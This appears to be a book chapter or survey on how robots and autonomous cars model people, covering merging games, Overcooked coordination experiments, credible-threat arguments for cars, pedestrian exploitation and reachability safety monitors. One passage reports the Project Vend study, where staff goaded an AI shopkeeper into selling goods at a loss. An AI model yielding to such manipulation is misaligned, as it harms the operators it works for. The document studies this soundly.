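This works only if the driver has to act without seeing what the robot chose. A driver who can see it will continue when the robot merges and yield when it waits, so the robot averages −10/14, or about −0.71. Against that driver the robot should always wait. Real drivers can usually see a car start to merge, so 0 is a more realistic figure than 3/14. The 3/14 is also only an average. If a hostile driver uses the best strategy, which is to yield 11 times in 14, the cars will crash in about one encounter out of 65. Engineers who plan for the worst case in continuous motion use *reachability analysis*, which works out every position the other car could reach and keeps the robot clear of a collision.

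### Why a guarantee carries over in one kind of game and not in the other

Suppose the robot has prepared for a perfect opponent or partner but meets someone less capable. Let *V*(π, σ) be the robot's average reward when it uses strategy π and the person uses σ. Let π\* be the robot's strategy and σ\* the perfect play it prepared for.

zero-sum game: *V*(π\*, σ) ≥ *V*(π\*, σ\*) for every σ

shared-goal game: *V*(π\*, σ) ≤ *V*(π\*, σ\*) for every σ

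Both inequalities follow from what "perfect" means. A perfect opponent picks the play that hurts the robot most, so the robot's reward against that opponent is the lowest it can get, whatever the person does. A perfect partner picks the play that helps most, so the reward with that partner is only an upper limit, and the robot may do much worse if the person plays differently.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games in which an AI moves and then a person replies. In the competitive game, the AI makes a move that should earn it 3 against a sensible opponent, but the opponent blunders and the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, the AI makes a move that leads to 8 if the person replies well, but the person replies badly and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

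This suggests an explanation for a puzzle of the late 2010s. AI systems were beating experts at Go and StarCraft after training mainly in *self-play*, that is, by playing against copies of themselves. They had prepared for opponents unlike the people they met, and it did not seem to hurt them. On this account it should hurt a great deal once the person is a teammate. (A trained system only approximates the perfect strategy, so even in a competitive game an opponent may find a way below the floor. The size of that shortfall is the system's exploitability.)

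### The Overcooked experiment

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in 2019 with a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, plate the soup and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. The game has five layouts that pose different problems, including a cramped room where the cooks bump into each other and a divided kitchen where neither can finish a soup alone.

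Some AI cooks learned by self-play or by playing with a small population of other AI cooks. Others learned with a model of a human player. To build this model, the researchers used *behavior cloning*. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained a network to copy what the players did. A second model, made from separate recordings, simulated a new human partner in the tests.

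The self-play cooks scored very well with their own copies but far worse with the stand-in. The cooks trained with the human model did much better with the stand-in. Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person with one type of AI partner. Training with the human model gave higher scores in three of the kitchens and roughly matched the best alternative in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), though smaller than in simulation. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play cooks usually acted as if everyone would circulate the same way, and they kept colliding with a person going the other way until the person gave in.

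The appendix reports that many participants made no real attempt to cook, and instead watched the AI and got in its way. The researchers guessed that these participants were testing where it would break. They excluded these games from the main analysis, discarding 41 in total, though some of the 41 may have been faulty recordings. When the uncooperative games were put back, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). So the best-known evidence for modelling people in shared tasks leaves out the people who tried to obstruct the AI.

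### Later work on playing with strangers

The 2019 study presented its result as a case for learning from human data. Later experiments support the warning about perfect partners but weaken the case for human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play cooks separately and saved a copy of each at the beginning, middle and end of training. They then trained a new cook to work with all of these copies. In a study with 114 people, the new cook outscored cooks trained through self-play or with a model cloned from human play, and people preferred it. When the earlier versions were left out of training, deliveries with a partner that moved at random dropped from 8.6 a game to 1.0.

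Variety may help because it leaves fewer situations unfamiliar. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that most failures in the original game come from unfamiliar situations rather than clashing conventions. If a partner leaves a plate on the wrong counter, a cook trained by self-play can end up in a situation it has never seen, and it may freeze in a corner. They kept self-play but started training games from situations that arise when strangers play together. In the divided kitchen, the gap between scores with a copy and scores with a stranger shrank from 61 points to 8. In two other kitchens it shrank from 118 to 71 and from 104 to 44, so unfamiliarity explains much of the problem there but not all of it.

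Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) found in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that self-play across a wide range of kitchens produces cooks that can work with new people, a possibility Carroll and colleagues had suggested. In November 2026, Zhang, Liang and colleagues combined varied kitchens with varied partners in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. With 73 people in two kitchens, their cook beat five earlier methods, even though it had never trained in those kitchens and most of the others had.

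The strongest recent scores come from language models that write a program to play the game, test it against itself and revise it. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tried this on a harder version of *Overcooked*. In one kitchen where partners have to settle on a convention as they play, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 194 with a copy of themselves and −30 with a stranger. Programs written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 with a copy and 218 with a stranger. The strangers were other programs, and Chirra and colleagues warn against taking the results as evidence of safe coordination with people.

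Good coordination with strangers is therefore much more achievable than it looked in 2019. But all of these strangers share the goal of delivering the soup. *Ad hoc teamwork*, the field that studies cooperation without prior practice, considers only partners whose goals never conflict, as *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) notes. We can learn about clumsy, inexperienced and unconventional people from its results, but very little about hostile ones.

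### Cooperation and defence call for opposite errors

Every human model is wrong somewhere, so its designer has to choose which way it should err. No single model can err on the safe side for both partners and opponents. In a shared task, overestimating the person is more dangerous, because underestimating a partner's skill wastes some time while overestimating it may make the task fail. Against a hostile person, underestimating is more dangerous, because a robot that overestimates its opponent still gets its guaranteed value.

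Applying worst-case training to teamwork shows how badly the two mix. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, explain that an adversary rewarded for lowering the team's score will learn to sabotage the task. They restricted the adversary to partners generated by a network that had learned only from cooperative play. The worst-case search still settled on useless partners, such as one that stood in a corner. They then had the adversary maximise *regret* instead:

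regret = partner's score with a copy of itself − partner's score with the AI

A partner that can't cook with anyone scores nothing in either case, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. The search therefore moves towards competent partners whom the AI handles badly. In a study with 40 people, the resulting cook scored 38% higher than the previous best method in the more complex of two kitchens, with no significant difference in the other. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) also uses regret to generate difficult teammates. The method works by excluding saboteurs from training, which is reasonable for cooking but would be a serious omission for driving.

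Suppose a fraction ε of the drivers a robot meets are fully hostile and the rest are best responders. The robot's average payoff is 3 − 13ε if it merges and 1 − ε if it waits, so merging is better as long as fewer than one driver in six is hostile. If the payoff for a crash is −1,000 instead of −10, the threshold falls to about one in 500. The right human model therefore depends on how common hostile drivers are and how bad a crash would be, and experiments with cooperative partners can't determine either.

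### Can a robot prepare for everyone?

Building a robot to cope with every possible person does not avoid the choice, because coordination depends on ruling some people out. In the earlier example of people walking towards each other, no side suits both those who keep left and those who keep right. A robot designed to guarantee a result with either kind of person can only pick a side at random, and will end up face to face with the other person half the time.

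Learning from experience does not fully solve this. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, describe a repeated game between Alice and Bob. One possible Bob cooperates for a payoff of 2 a round until Alice plays her second action, after which the payoff is 1 a round forever. Another possible Bob makes the same switch if she plays her first action. Alice cannot tell which Bob she has until she has moved, so the best average she can guarantee against both is 1.5.

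These Bobs hold grudges, but the paper's main theorem also covers a forgiving Bob. Alice and Bob each pick one of *N* actions every round and score 1 if they match. With a forgiving Bob, if Alice commits to one action, her long-run average score settles at a value that her past mistakes do not affect. Even so, for every learning method Alice might use, some forgiving Bob leaves her worse off than the best fixed action would, by almost ½ × ((*N* − 2)/*N*)² or more. With ten actions, that is 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

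In the proof, Bob plays at random at first. If Alice's method keeps exploring, Bob starts to match her only after she has stayed with an action for longer than her method is likely to, so she keeps moving on too soon. If her method eventually settles, Bob responds to just one action, which he picks because she is unlikely to settle on it. Bob needs complete knowledge of Alice's method to do this, and in the general case no computer may be able to carry out his strategy. The theorem rules out a guarantee but leaves open how well a robot might do with the people it is likely to meet.

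Designers can also prepare for a limited range of people. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) train an agent for the least favourable mix of partners instead of assuming one particular mix. The agent was more robust on cooking tasks than agents trained with self-play or best-response learning, but someone still has to decide which partners the mix can include.

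Loftin and Oliehoek propose narrowing the range by assuming that people adapt rationally, so that their actions are always a best response to some plausible belief about their partner. This excludes the Bobs of the theorem and brings back something close to the best-response model. In traffic, though, it would also include the driver who refuses to brake because the robot always backs off, since that driver is best-responding to the robot's usual behavior instead of its current plan.

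## People who do not give way, and people who learn that the robot will

A robot that plans around a driver's best response may wrongly count on the driver to yield, or it may yield so reliably that drivers learn to keep going. The obvious fix for either problem makes the other worse. For example, a robot that expects less cooperation will have fewer collisions, but it will also give way more often, so people who notice this have less reason to cooperate.

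### When the driver doesn't make room

Fisac and colleagues object that the 2016 merging planner treats the driver as a pure follower, who adapts completely to the robot's future path and never tries to change it. It also assumes the driver can see that path or predict it exactly, which they consider unrealistic except over very short horizons. Three of these colleagues, Sadigh, Sastry and Dragan, helped design the planner.

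The planning horizon matters because a longer plan includes more actions that the driver can't yet see. A two-second plan may include a lane change that the robot has not begun, and the driver can't make room for it without knowing it is planned.

Fisac and colleagues tested a planner that makes this assumption on a simulated two-lane highway. They gave it a two-second horizon and started its search from several different manoeuvres, to reduce the chance that a short horizon or a poor local optimum would explain its mistakes. They put the robot behind a driver who held a steady 24 metres per second on a road with a normal speed of about 30. The robot was set to drive faster, and at every step it predicted that the driver would accelerate as hard as possible for the next second. The driver never did, so the robot braked abruptly to avoid a collision and stayed behind.

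Frequent replanning limited the damage from wrong guesses in the route-planning game, but it did not help here. The robot could see where the driver was but was wrong about what the driver knew, so it made the same wrong prediction each time it replanned.

The collision in these simulations involved the part of the 2016 method that accounts for how the driver's response changes with the robot's plan. Fisac and colleagues left this term out of their main experiments, so the robot treated the driver's latest predicted response as fixed each time it improved its plan. With the term included, the robot drove more aggressively in some situations. In a difficult merge, where the robot started behind the driver in the next lane, it cut across before it had finished overtaking, and the cars collided. One version of the planner was just as aggressive in an overtaking test. The term made no difference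 elsewhere and takes much more computing, so Fisac and colleagues preferred to omit it.

The cars collided when the researchers added the 2016 term to their own new planner, so the result does not show the original planner crashing. The human drivers were also simulated. They correctly predicted the robot's path for the next half-second and chose a good response, but the robot still hit one of them. The assumption can therefore cause a crash even when the person is attentive and has no ill will, but the simulations do not show how often that would happen on a road.

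### Planning for a driver who can influence the robot

The two-level planner mentioned earlier addresses this by using a coarse five-second game to guide a detailed half-second plan. At each half-second step of the game, the robot acts, the driver sees that action and responds, the cars move, and both choose again, so the driver never needs to know the robot's whole plan. The game models the driver as noisily rational, so the robot also allows for poor responses.

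The driver is still a follower within each step but can now influence the next one. Suppose the driver speeds up to close a gap. The robot then has less room at the next step, and merging may no longer be its best action. The robot can foresee this because it solves the game backwards. It works out the best action for every possible position at the last step, uses those results to find the best action one step earlier, and continues back to the present. This gives each position a value *V*, the total reward the robot can expect from there. The detailed planner adds this value to its own short calculation:

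reward for a half-second plan = reward during the half-second + *V*(position at the end)

To keep the coarse game small, Fisac and colleagues describe the two cars by the distance between them along the road, their difference in speed, and the robot's position across the road. A larger version adds the driver's position across the road. The two versions have about 74,000 and 227,000 states, compared with 100 million for the full description. The coarse game changed the outcome in all three of the main tests:

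| Robot's starting position | Detailed planner alone | Guided by the coarse game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ahead of the driver, in the next lane | Merges slowly | Merges quickly |
| Behind the driver, in the next lane | Overtakes but never merges | Overtakes and merges in front |
| Behind the driver, in the same lane | Speeds up, then brakes and stays behind | Overtakes |

In the last test, the robot with the larger game first pulled up close behind the driver, expecting the driver to have a reason to change lanes and let it pass. If the driver didn't move over, the robot changed lanes itself and passed. The pure-follower planner lacked a good fallback for when its attempt to influence the driver failed. The robot overtook when β, its confidence in its human model, was 1 and stayed behind when β was below 0.3, so lowering β when the model fits badly can make a robot more careful.

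Tailgating is bad driving, but the robot did it because its reward function favoured being ahead of the driver and going slightly faster. Fisac and colleagues say that solving the game need not make a car more aggressive, because its behaviour depends on the reward its designers choose.

### Making it easier to give way

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, change that reward. They observe that planners of the 2016 kind have started to cut people off and to inch forward at intersections so as to go first. Their remedy is to penalise the robot for the inconvenience it causes:

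courtesy penalty = λ × max(0, driver's cost under the robot's plan − driver's cost in an alternative)

Cost here is the opposite of reward, and λ sets how much weight the robot gives to the inconvenience it causes the driver. That inconvenience is measured against an alternative, which could be a road without the robot, a robot that exists only to help the driver, or a robot that carries on as it was. The choice of alternative can decide who goes first. In one simulation, a driver wanted to turn right as the robot approached from the left. When the alternative was the robot carrying on as it was, the robot went first because doing so caused no extra inconvenience. With either of the other alternatives, which are better for the driver, it slowed down and let the driver go.

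In simulated lane changes, a more courteous robot left a larger gap, so the human driver braked less or not at all. If the human was going fast enough, the robot merged behind them. Sun and colleagues also found that adding courtesy to a model of human driving brought its predictions significantly closer to recorded traffic, which suggests many people already drive courteously.

Courtesy also gives some protection against drivers who do not respond. In the invented example of a robot edging into a driver's lane, the selfish robot edges in by 2 and gets a reward of −2 if the driver never brakes. With a courtesy penalty of weight λ = ½, measured against the road without the robot, it edges in by only 1 and gets 0 if the driver never brakes. If the driver brakes as predicted, courtesy lowers the robot's own reward, excluding the penalty, only from 1 to 0.75.

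The courteous robot still assumes that the driver only responds to its plan, so it has no way to adapt if drivers start planning around its courtesy.

### When the robot always backs off

A designer who worries mainly about collisions can make the robot yield in every conflict. With a single driver, the robot loses little by yielding. The driver continues and gets 3, and the robot waits and gets 1. On a busy road, though, more drivers follow, and a robot that yields to all of them may never join the motorway. This is the "frozen robot" problem again, except that people now have a reason to cause it.

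The robot might be able to prevent this by sometimes refusing to yield. Suppose it decides in advance either to merge whatever the driver does, with probability *q*, or to wait. The driver knows *q* but not which the robot has chosen.

driver's average payoff from yielding = 1 × *q* + 0 × (1 − *q*) = *q*

driver's average payoff from continuing = −10 × *q* + 3 × (1 − *q*) = 3 − 13*q*

Yielding is better when *q* is greater than 3 − 13*q*, or above 3/14 (about 21%). So a self-interested driver will yield only if the robot would merge regardless at least 3 times in 14. At exactly 3/14 the driver is indifferent, which is why the same number appears in the equilibrium where both players randomise.

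A threat that small isn't worth making in this form. The robot merges into a yielding driver's gap only 3 times in 14 and wastes the gap otherwise, so it averages 9/14, or about 0.64, when it could get 1 by always waiting. To do better than waiting, it has to merge more than one time in three. A robot that can wait to see what the driver does should take the gap whenever the driver yields, and press on with probability *q* only when the driver continues. The driver is then certain to get 1 by yielding, the threshold falls to 2/13, and the robot gets 3 from every driver who yields.

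The driver also has to believe the threat. Once the driver has committed to continuing, the robot gets 1 by waiting and −10 by merging, so a robot that reconsiders at the last moment will wait. Game theorists call a threat *credible* if the player would carry it out. Programmers can make the threat credible by removing the robot's chance to reconsider, but the robot will then sometimes cause a crash it could have avoided.

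With a more realistic price for a crash, the robot can make the threat much less often. If the driver's payoff from a crash is −*C* instead of −10, the threshold becomes 3/(4 + *C*):

| Driver's payoff from a crash | How often the robot must merge regardless | Average crash loss for a driver who continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | 21% | 2.1 |
| −1,000 | 0.3% | 3.0 |
| −1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3.0 |

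The last column is the crash payoff multiplied by the probability of a crash. It does not shrink as crashes become rarer, because deterring someone who would gain from pushing ahead requires an expected harm that matches the gain. Rarer crashes therefore deter that person only if each crash is worse.

Suppose a robot never presses on, and a driver starts out treating every value of *q* as equally likely. After seeing the robot give way *n* times out of *n*, the driver's estimate of *q* is 1/(*n* + 2). With the original payoffs, three such observations bring the estimate below 3/14. With a crash payoff of −1,000, the threshold is lower and it takes 333 observations. Few people will watch that many merges, but they don't need to if they hear that the cars always stop. If every car in a fleet runs the same software, what people learn about one car also applies to the rest.

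### Pedestrians and self-driving cars

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) made this argument about people crossing the road. The argument starts from the game of *chicken*, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The merging game is closely related.

On most streets today, pedestrians yield to cars even when the pedestrians have the right of way. They have far more to lose from a collision, and the driver might be drunk or not paying attention. This unreliability makes the threat of a collision credible, even though drivers don't intend it. A self-driving car is never drunk or distracted, and it follows the law. A pedestrian who knows this can step out with little fear, as long as the car has enough distance to see them and brake. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, the pedestrian in Millard-Ball's model gave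 way to a conventional car but not to a self-driving one.

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) describes what might follow in a dense city. Pedestrians would cross wherever they liked, cyclists would ride in the middle of the lane, and self-driving cars might cut in front of one another, since the other car would brake. Car journeys would slow down, and some people would walk or cycle instead. Planners could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or they could give more streets over to pedestrians.

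Some of this would not be exploitation. A pedestrian who has the right of way and stops deferring to cars is only exercising a legal right. The pedestrian has no obligation to keep deferring, even though the robot's designers may have counted on it when they estimated journey times.

The argument also requires that people can tell which cars drive themselves, as Millard-Ball accepts in The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*. While automated and conventional cars share the road, a pedestrian who can't tell them apart may wait, because the car could have a distracted human driver. Hulse's *Pedestrians perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing* links the argument to an older idea called *risk compensation*, which holds that people offset the benefit of safety measures by taking more risks. If that applies here, pedestrians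 may take less care around cars that feel safe, even if they aren't consciously playing a game.

### Chicken, one step at a time

At a real crossing, both sides have several chances to slow down. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models this with a game now known as Sequential Chicken. A car and a pedestrian approach the same point along rows of squares. On each turn, they simultaneously choose to move one square or two. A player who slows down loses time, but arriving together is far worse.

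The solution works backwards from the crossing point. If the car and the pedestrian are level, each chooses at random whether to slow down, and the chance of slowing rises towards one half per turn as they get closer. Once one slows and the other doesn't, the faster one goes first. But it is always possible that neither slows in time, and Fox and colleagues conclude that when position is the only signal, the best strategies for both sides must leave some chance of a collision. This is because, much as in the merging game, the pedestrian would never need to yield if the car were certain to yield eventually.

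Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, suggest replacing rare collisions with frequent but much smaller penalties. The car could, for example, come close enough to make a pedestrian uncomfortable. To work out how close, they compare the distance the car needs to stop with the distance at which the pedestrian can still get clear:

car's stopping distance = *v*_car × *t*_car + *v*_car² ÷ (2μ*g*)

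pedestrian's escape distance = *v*_car × *t*_ped + *w* × *v*_car ÷ *v*_ped

The *v* terms are speeds, the *t* terms reaction times, μ the grip of the tyres, *g* gravity and *w* the width of the car. If a car 1.8 metres wide travels at 5 metres per second, a pedestrian walks at 1.4, both take one second to react and μ is 0.7, the car needs 6.8 metres to stop. The pedestrian needs the car to be at least 11.4 metres away to cross in time. Between those distances the car can still prevent a collision but the pedestrian can't. Camara and Fox call this the *trust zone*, because the pedestrian has to trust the car to stop.

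The trust zone also explains why stepping out works so well against a cautious car. Someone who enters the road when the car is nine metres away can no longer get clear by walking on. They have in effect committed themselves, like the driver who refuses to brake, and a car that always stops when it can will stop for them.

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, April 2026) reported the first test of this approach with a real vehicle. The researchers programmed a small self-driving car to play Sequential Chicken, and 27 people each crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the car moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and a passenger could stop it at once by releasing a handle. To slow the pedestrians to match, the researchers told them to place one foot on every floor tile. They also said the car might let the pedestrians pass or try to go first.

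The pedestrians' behavior followed the model's pattern. Few had slowed down when they were four metres from the crossing point, but if the car kept going, nearly all had done so by the time they reached it. They won 57% of the contested situations, but this is weak evidence of who has the advantage, because the experimenter adjusted the car's starting point after each crossing to produce as many close contests as possible. The car started closer if the pedestrian had won and further away if the car had.

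People seemed to attach a low penalty to a collision. The model fitted best when the penalty equalled three seconds of lost time, whereas Soni and Fox would expect something like millions of seconds in real traffic. The car was slow, the passenger could intervene, and part of the penalty may have been discomfort at a near miss. The passenger made three emergency stops, and the people involved all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would not have been so aggressive without this protection. This risk compensation is awkward for the theory, because any safety system that people know about lowers the penalty they expect from a collision, and the table above shows that a lower penalty calls for a more frequent threat.

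### Would any threat be acceptable?

A public UK consultation on automated vehicles asked whether developers could ever program a car to "edge through" pedestrians, so that someone who did not move would face some chance of injury. According to the Scottish Law Commission, 125 respondents addressed the question. About 60 were strongly against, and about 30 argued in favour, mostly with limits or safeguards. People chose whether to respond, so these numbers do not measure public opinion.

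Fox made the strongest case for vehicles posing a credible threat. Other road users will learn that a completely safe vehicle always gives way, Fox argued, and it will then be unable to make any progress. The vehicle would carry out the threat extremely rarely, but its programming would have to include some small probability of doing so.

Several opponents raised the danger to disabled people. The charity DeafblindUK said that edging would be acceptable only if sensors could stop the car before it touched anyone who was unable to see, hear or move out of the way. This is a moral objection, but it also shows a gap in the game theory. A threat changes the behavior only of people who notice it, understand it and can respond. Everyone else faces the same risk without changing what they do. The calculation of the 3/14 threshold assumes that every driver knows *q*, which a small child or a blind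 pedestrian doesn't know.

Even a very small threat of pressing on can cause many collisions across a fleet. Suppose a crash has a payoff of −1,000, so that the robot must press on in 0.3% of cases where the other person does not yield. Over a million contested encounters, if one person in a hundred fails to respond for innocent reasons, the fleet will collide with about 30 of these people.

This might be illegal too. Camara and Fox point out that if a car kills someone because of a deliberate programming decision, a court might treat the death as premeditated. They also consider the legal status of smaller penalties unclear.

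Other respondents looked for measures milder than a physical threat. Apollo Vehicle Safety, an engineering consultancy, distinguished between edging forward to encourage people to move and deliberately allowing contact. The Freight Transport Association would accept edging among pedestrians who were already moving, but not towards people standing still. Respondents also suggested audible warnings, sprayed water, routes that avoid crowds, handing control to a person in the car, and new offences for obstructing automated vehicles. The charity Sustrans strongly opposed any law that would stop people crossing where they wish.

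Edging forward slowly, with the brakes ready to prevent any contact, seems the most defensible of these options. It shows people that the car is trying to get through, and most will probably move. But anyone who knows that the car will stop can ignore it. A determined pedestrian is therefore least likely to yield to the kinds of threat that society is likely to accept.

### What people do to robots in practice

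Game theory can show that people would gain by exploiting a cautious robot, but finding out how many do so requires observation. Camara and Fox cite a questionnaire and a video study as evidence that pedestrians may take advantage of cars that always stop, once they understand how the cars behave.

The clearest cases of obstruction come from children, as in the shopping-mall study described earlier. To find out why, researchers spent 13 days interviewing children who had seriously abused a robot in a mall, and obtained 23 usable interviews, with children aged five to nine. Most had done it because they were curious how the robot would react or because they enjoyed it. About half believed the robot could perceive what they were doing.

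These children wanted a reaction rather than a faster route, so the merging game describes them poorly. A robot that stops or turns away gives them a reaction, which may encourage another attempt, while one that stands firm gives them something else to test. *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda, 2024) explores a different response, in which the robot shows anger as the abuse begins. Like a car that comes uncomfortably close, an angry robot gives the child a mild reason to back off, but the discomfort is social rather than physical. Children who want a reaction might enjoy the anger too.

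People can also exploit the willingness to please of an AI that has no body. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic recounted that December that employees had goaded the AI shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, into selling products at a substantial loss, particularly tungsten cubes. After the first phase, the company concluded that "we would not hire Claudius". A second phase with stronger models and better tools made money, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that manipulation by people remained a significant problem. Haggling with a shopkeeper carries none of the danger of stepping in front of a car, so customers could keep trying with almost nothing to lose. They were also staff at an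 AI company and may have been unusually keen to find the shopkeeper's weaknesses.

Kanda (2023) writes in *Moral interaction for social robots* that most users have generally received human-like social robots well, although some bully or attack them. Kanda also worked on the shopping-mall studies and has seen plenty of abuse. IEEE Spectrum reports that even the attack on the hitchhiking robot hitchBOT brought an outpouring of support, and that adults, especially empathic ones, seem reluctant to abuse robots that respond in a lifelike way.

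In the test by Soni and Fox, people forced an emergency stop in only 3 of 540 crossings, even though they knew that someone would protect them. But the car did not always give way, and each person met it for only 20 crossings, so the result is weak evidence of how the same people would treat a car that had stopped for them every day for a year. The fact that people respond well to social robots doesn't settle this either, because someone can be friendly to a robot and still walk in front of it when they are late.

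A small minority of people can also delay a robot considerably in a crowded place. If 300 people an hour pass a delivery robot and one in 50 blocks it for a minute, the robot loses six minutes in every hour, so its designer has to plan for obstruction even though most people leave it alone. At the same rate, a robot that meets ten people an hour would lose an average of 12 seconds an hour.

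## Planning for the worst case, and relaxing it when the person fits the model

A robot can avoid collisions without knowing what the other person wants by staying out of every position from which that person could force one. Engineers usually build this protection as a *safety monitor*, software that overrides the planner only when a collision could become unavoidable. But there are a great many such positions, and people hardly ever force a collision from them, so a robot that avoids them all gets little done.

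### Working backwards from a collision

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis* finds the dangerous positions by starting from the collisions themselves:

1. Mark every state in which the robot and the person collide.
2. Step back one moment in time. Mark a state as unsafe if, whatever the robot does there, the person has an action that leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until it has gone back as far as the planning horizon.

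To write this as a formula, let ℓ(*x*) be the clearance between the robot and the person in state *x*, which is zero or less in a collision. *V*(*x*, *k*) is the smallest clearance over the next *k* steps if the robot does its best and the person does their worst:

*V*(*x*, 0) = ℓ(*x*)

*V*(*x*, *k*) = the smaller of ℓ(*x*) and max over *u*_R of min over *u*_H of *V*(next state, *k* − 1)

A state is unsafe if *V* is zero or less. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, use the continuous-time version, in which the max-min becomes

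max over *u*_R of min over *u*_H of ∇*V*(*x*) · *f*(*x*, *u*_R, *u*_H)

Here *f* is the rate at which the state changes, so the product is the rate at which the guaranteed clearance grows or shrinks. This is the maximin from the merging game, with distance in place of reward. The min is inside the max, so the person chooses after seeing the robot's action, like the driver who can see a car start to merge. When the robot reaches the edge of the unsafe set, the monitor takes over and applies the action that achieves the max.

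Suppose a robot joins a lane in front of a driver who is going 5 metres per second faster. Once in the lane, the robot can speed up by 2 metres per second every second, and the driver by 3. In the worst case, the driver closes 12 metres in two seconds, so with a two-second horizon the monitor treats any gap of 12 metres or less as unsafe. A longer horizon would require a larger gap, because the driver is still closing at 7 metres per second after two seconds.

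This guarantee assumes nothing about what the person wants or believes, so it covers hostile and deceptive people as well as distracted ones. It assumes physical limits on how hard the person can accelerate and steer. The robot must also start outside the unsafe set, and Tian and colleagues assume it can measure both parties' states accurately at all times. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, add that such guarantees depend on fast enough computing and strong enough motors and brakes. They also warn that a filter that acts only at the boundary may intervene abruptly, or have no safe action left, if the planner keeps directing the robot toward danger.

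### The frozen robot

The full worst-case monitor interrupts often. In simulations by Tian and colleagues, it took control in 23% of time steps when the robot merged at a roundabout and 28% when it changed lanes on a highway, even though the other driver behaved rationally. In one example, it made the robot abandon a merge that the driver was ready to allow.

In a crowd, every path forward may pass within somebody's reach. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, describe how the planner then classifies all forward paths as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. They found that this has little to do with the quality of the individual predictions or the uncertainty in them. If people fill a corridor and walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, the robot could know exactly where each of them would walk in its absence and still find no gap, because a gap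 opens only when people shift to let it through.

The robot therefore has to predict how people will make room for it. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds: the Case for Cooperation* reports that a planner that does this performed about as well as a human operator steering the robot remotely, at densities near one person per square metre. A planner that assumed no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and one that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre. So assuming the worst about people can make a robot less safe in a crowd, as well as slower.

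Freezing can also attract the behaviour it was meant to guard against. In Caltech's account of this research, Trautman found that passers-by generally ignore a robot that moves with purpose. Once it pauses, people start to harass it, a crowd may gather, and some will try to corner it. This is an anecdote, but it fits the shopping-mall studies. A robot in a crowd cannot move without people's cooperation, which an adversarial person can withhold.

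### Using β to measure how well the model fits

One compromise is for the robot to rely on its human model while the person behaves as the model predicts, and to become more careful when they don't. The robot can do this using the parameter β from the noisy-rationality formula.

As shown earlier, the robot in the merging game should merge only if β is above about 0.135. At β = 0.3, the driver yields to a merge with probability 0.96, so merging is worth about 2.5 on average and waiting is worth 0.7. At β = 0.1, the driver yields with probability only 0.75, so the robot should wait.

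The robot can estimate β by watching the driver approach, using the same kind of belief update that distinguished attentive drivers from distracted ones. Say the robot thinks β is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. At each moment the driver can ease off or speed up, and in the model easing off is worth 5 more to them than speeding up. The driver then speeds up with probability 0.18 if β is 0.3 and 0.38 if β is 0.1. The first time the driver speeds up, the robot's belief in β = 0.3 falls from 50% to 33%, and the second time it falls to 19%. Merging is better only while that belief is above about 31%, so the robot gives up the merge after the second observation.

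The driver may have a good reason to speed up, such as an ambulance behind them. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats β as a measure of the robot's confidence in its model rather than of the person's rationality. A low β means the model explains the person's recent actions badly, for whatever reason. The robot keeps a probability distribution over about ten values of β and gradually discounts old observations, so its confidence can recover.

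The researchers tested the method on a simulated four-rotor drone flying across a room where someone was walking. The robot predicted where the person might be at each future moment and rejected any path point with more than a 1% chance of collision. The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them with three robots. One estimated β, one kept it fixed at a low value, and one kept it fixed at a high value. When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill the robot didn't know about, the robot that estimated β kept a safer distance and also arrived sooner. When people headed for a goal the robot didn't know about, it kept a similar distance from them as the other two robots did but finished several seconds faster.

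The 1% limit is less strict than it sounds. To save time, the planner uses the highest risk at any single moment instead of the risk over the whole path. If a path had ten moments, each with an independent 1% risk, the total risk would be nearly 10%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

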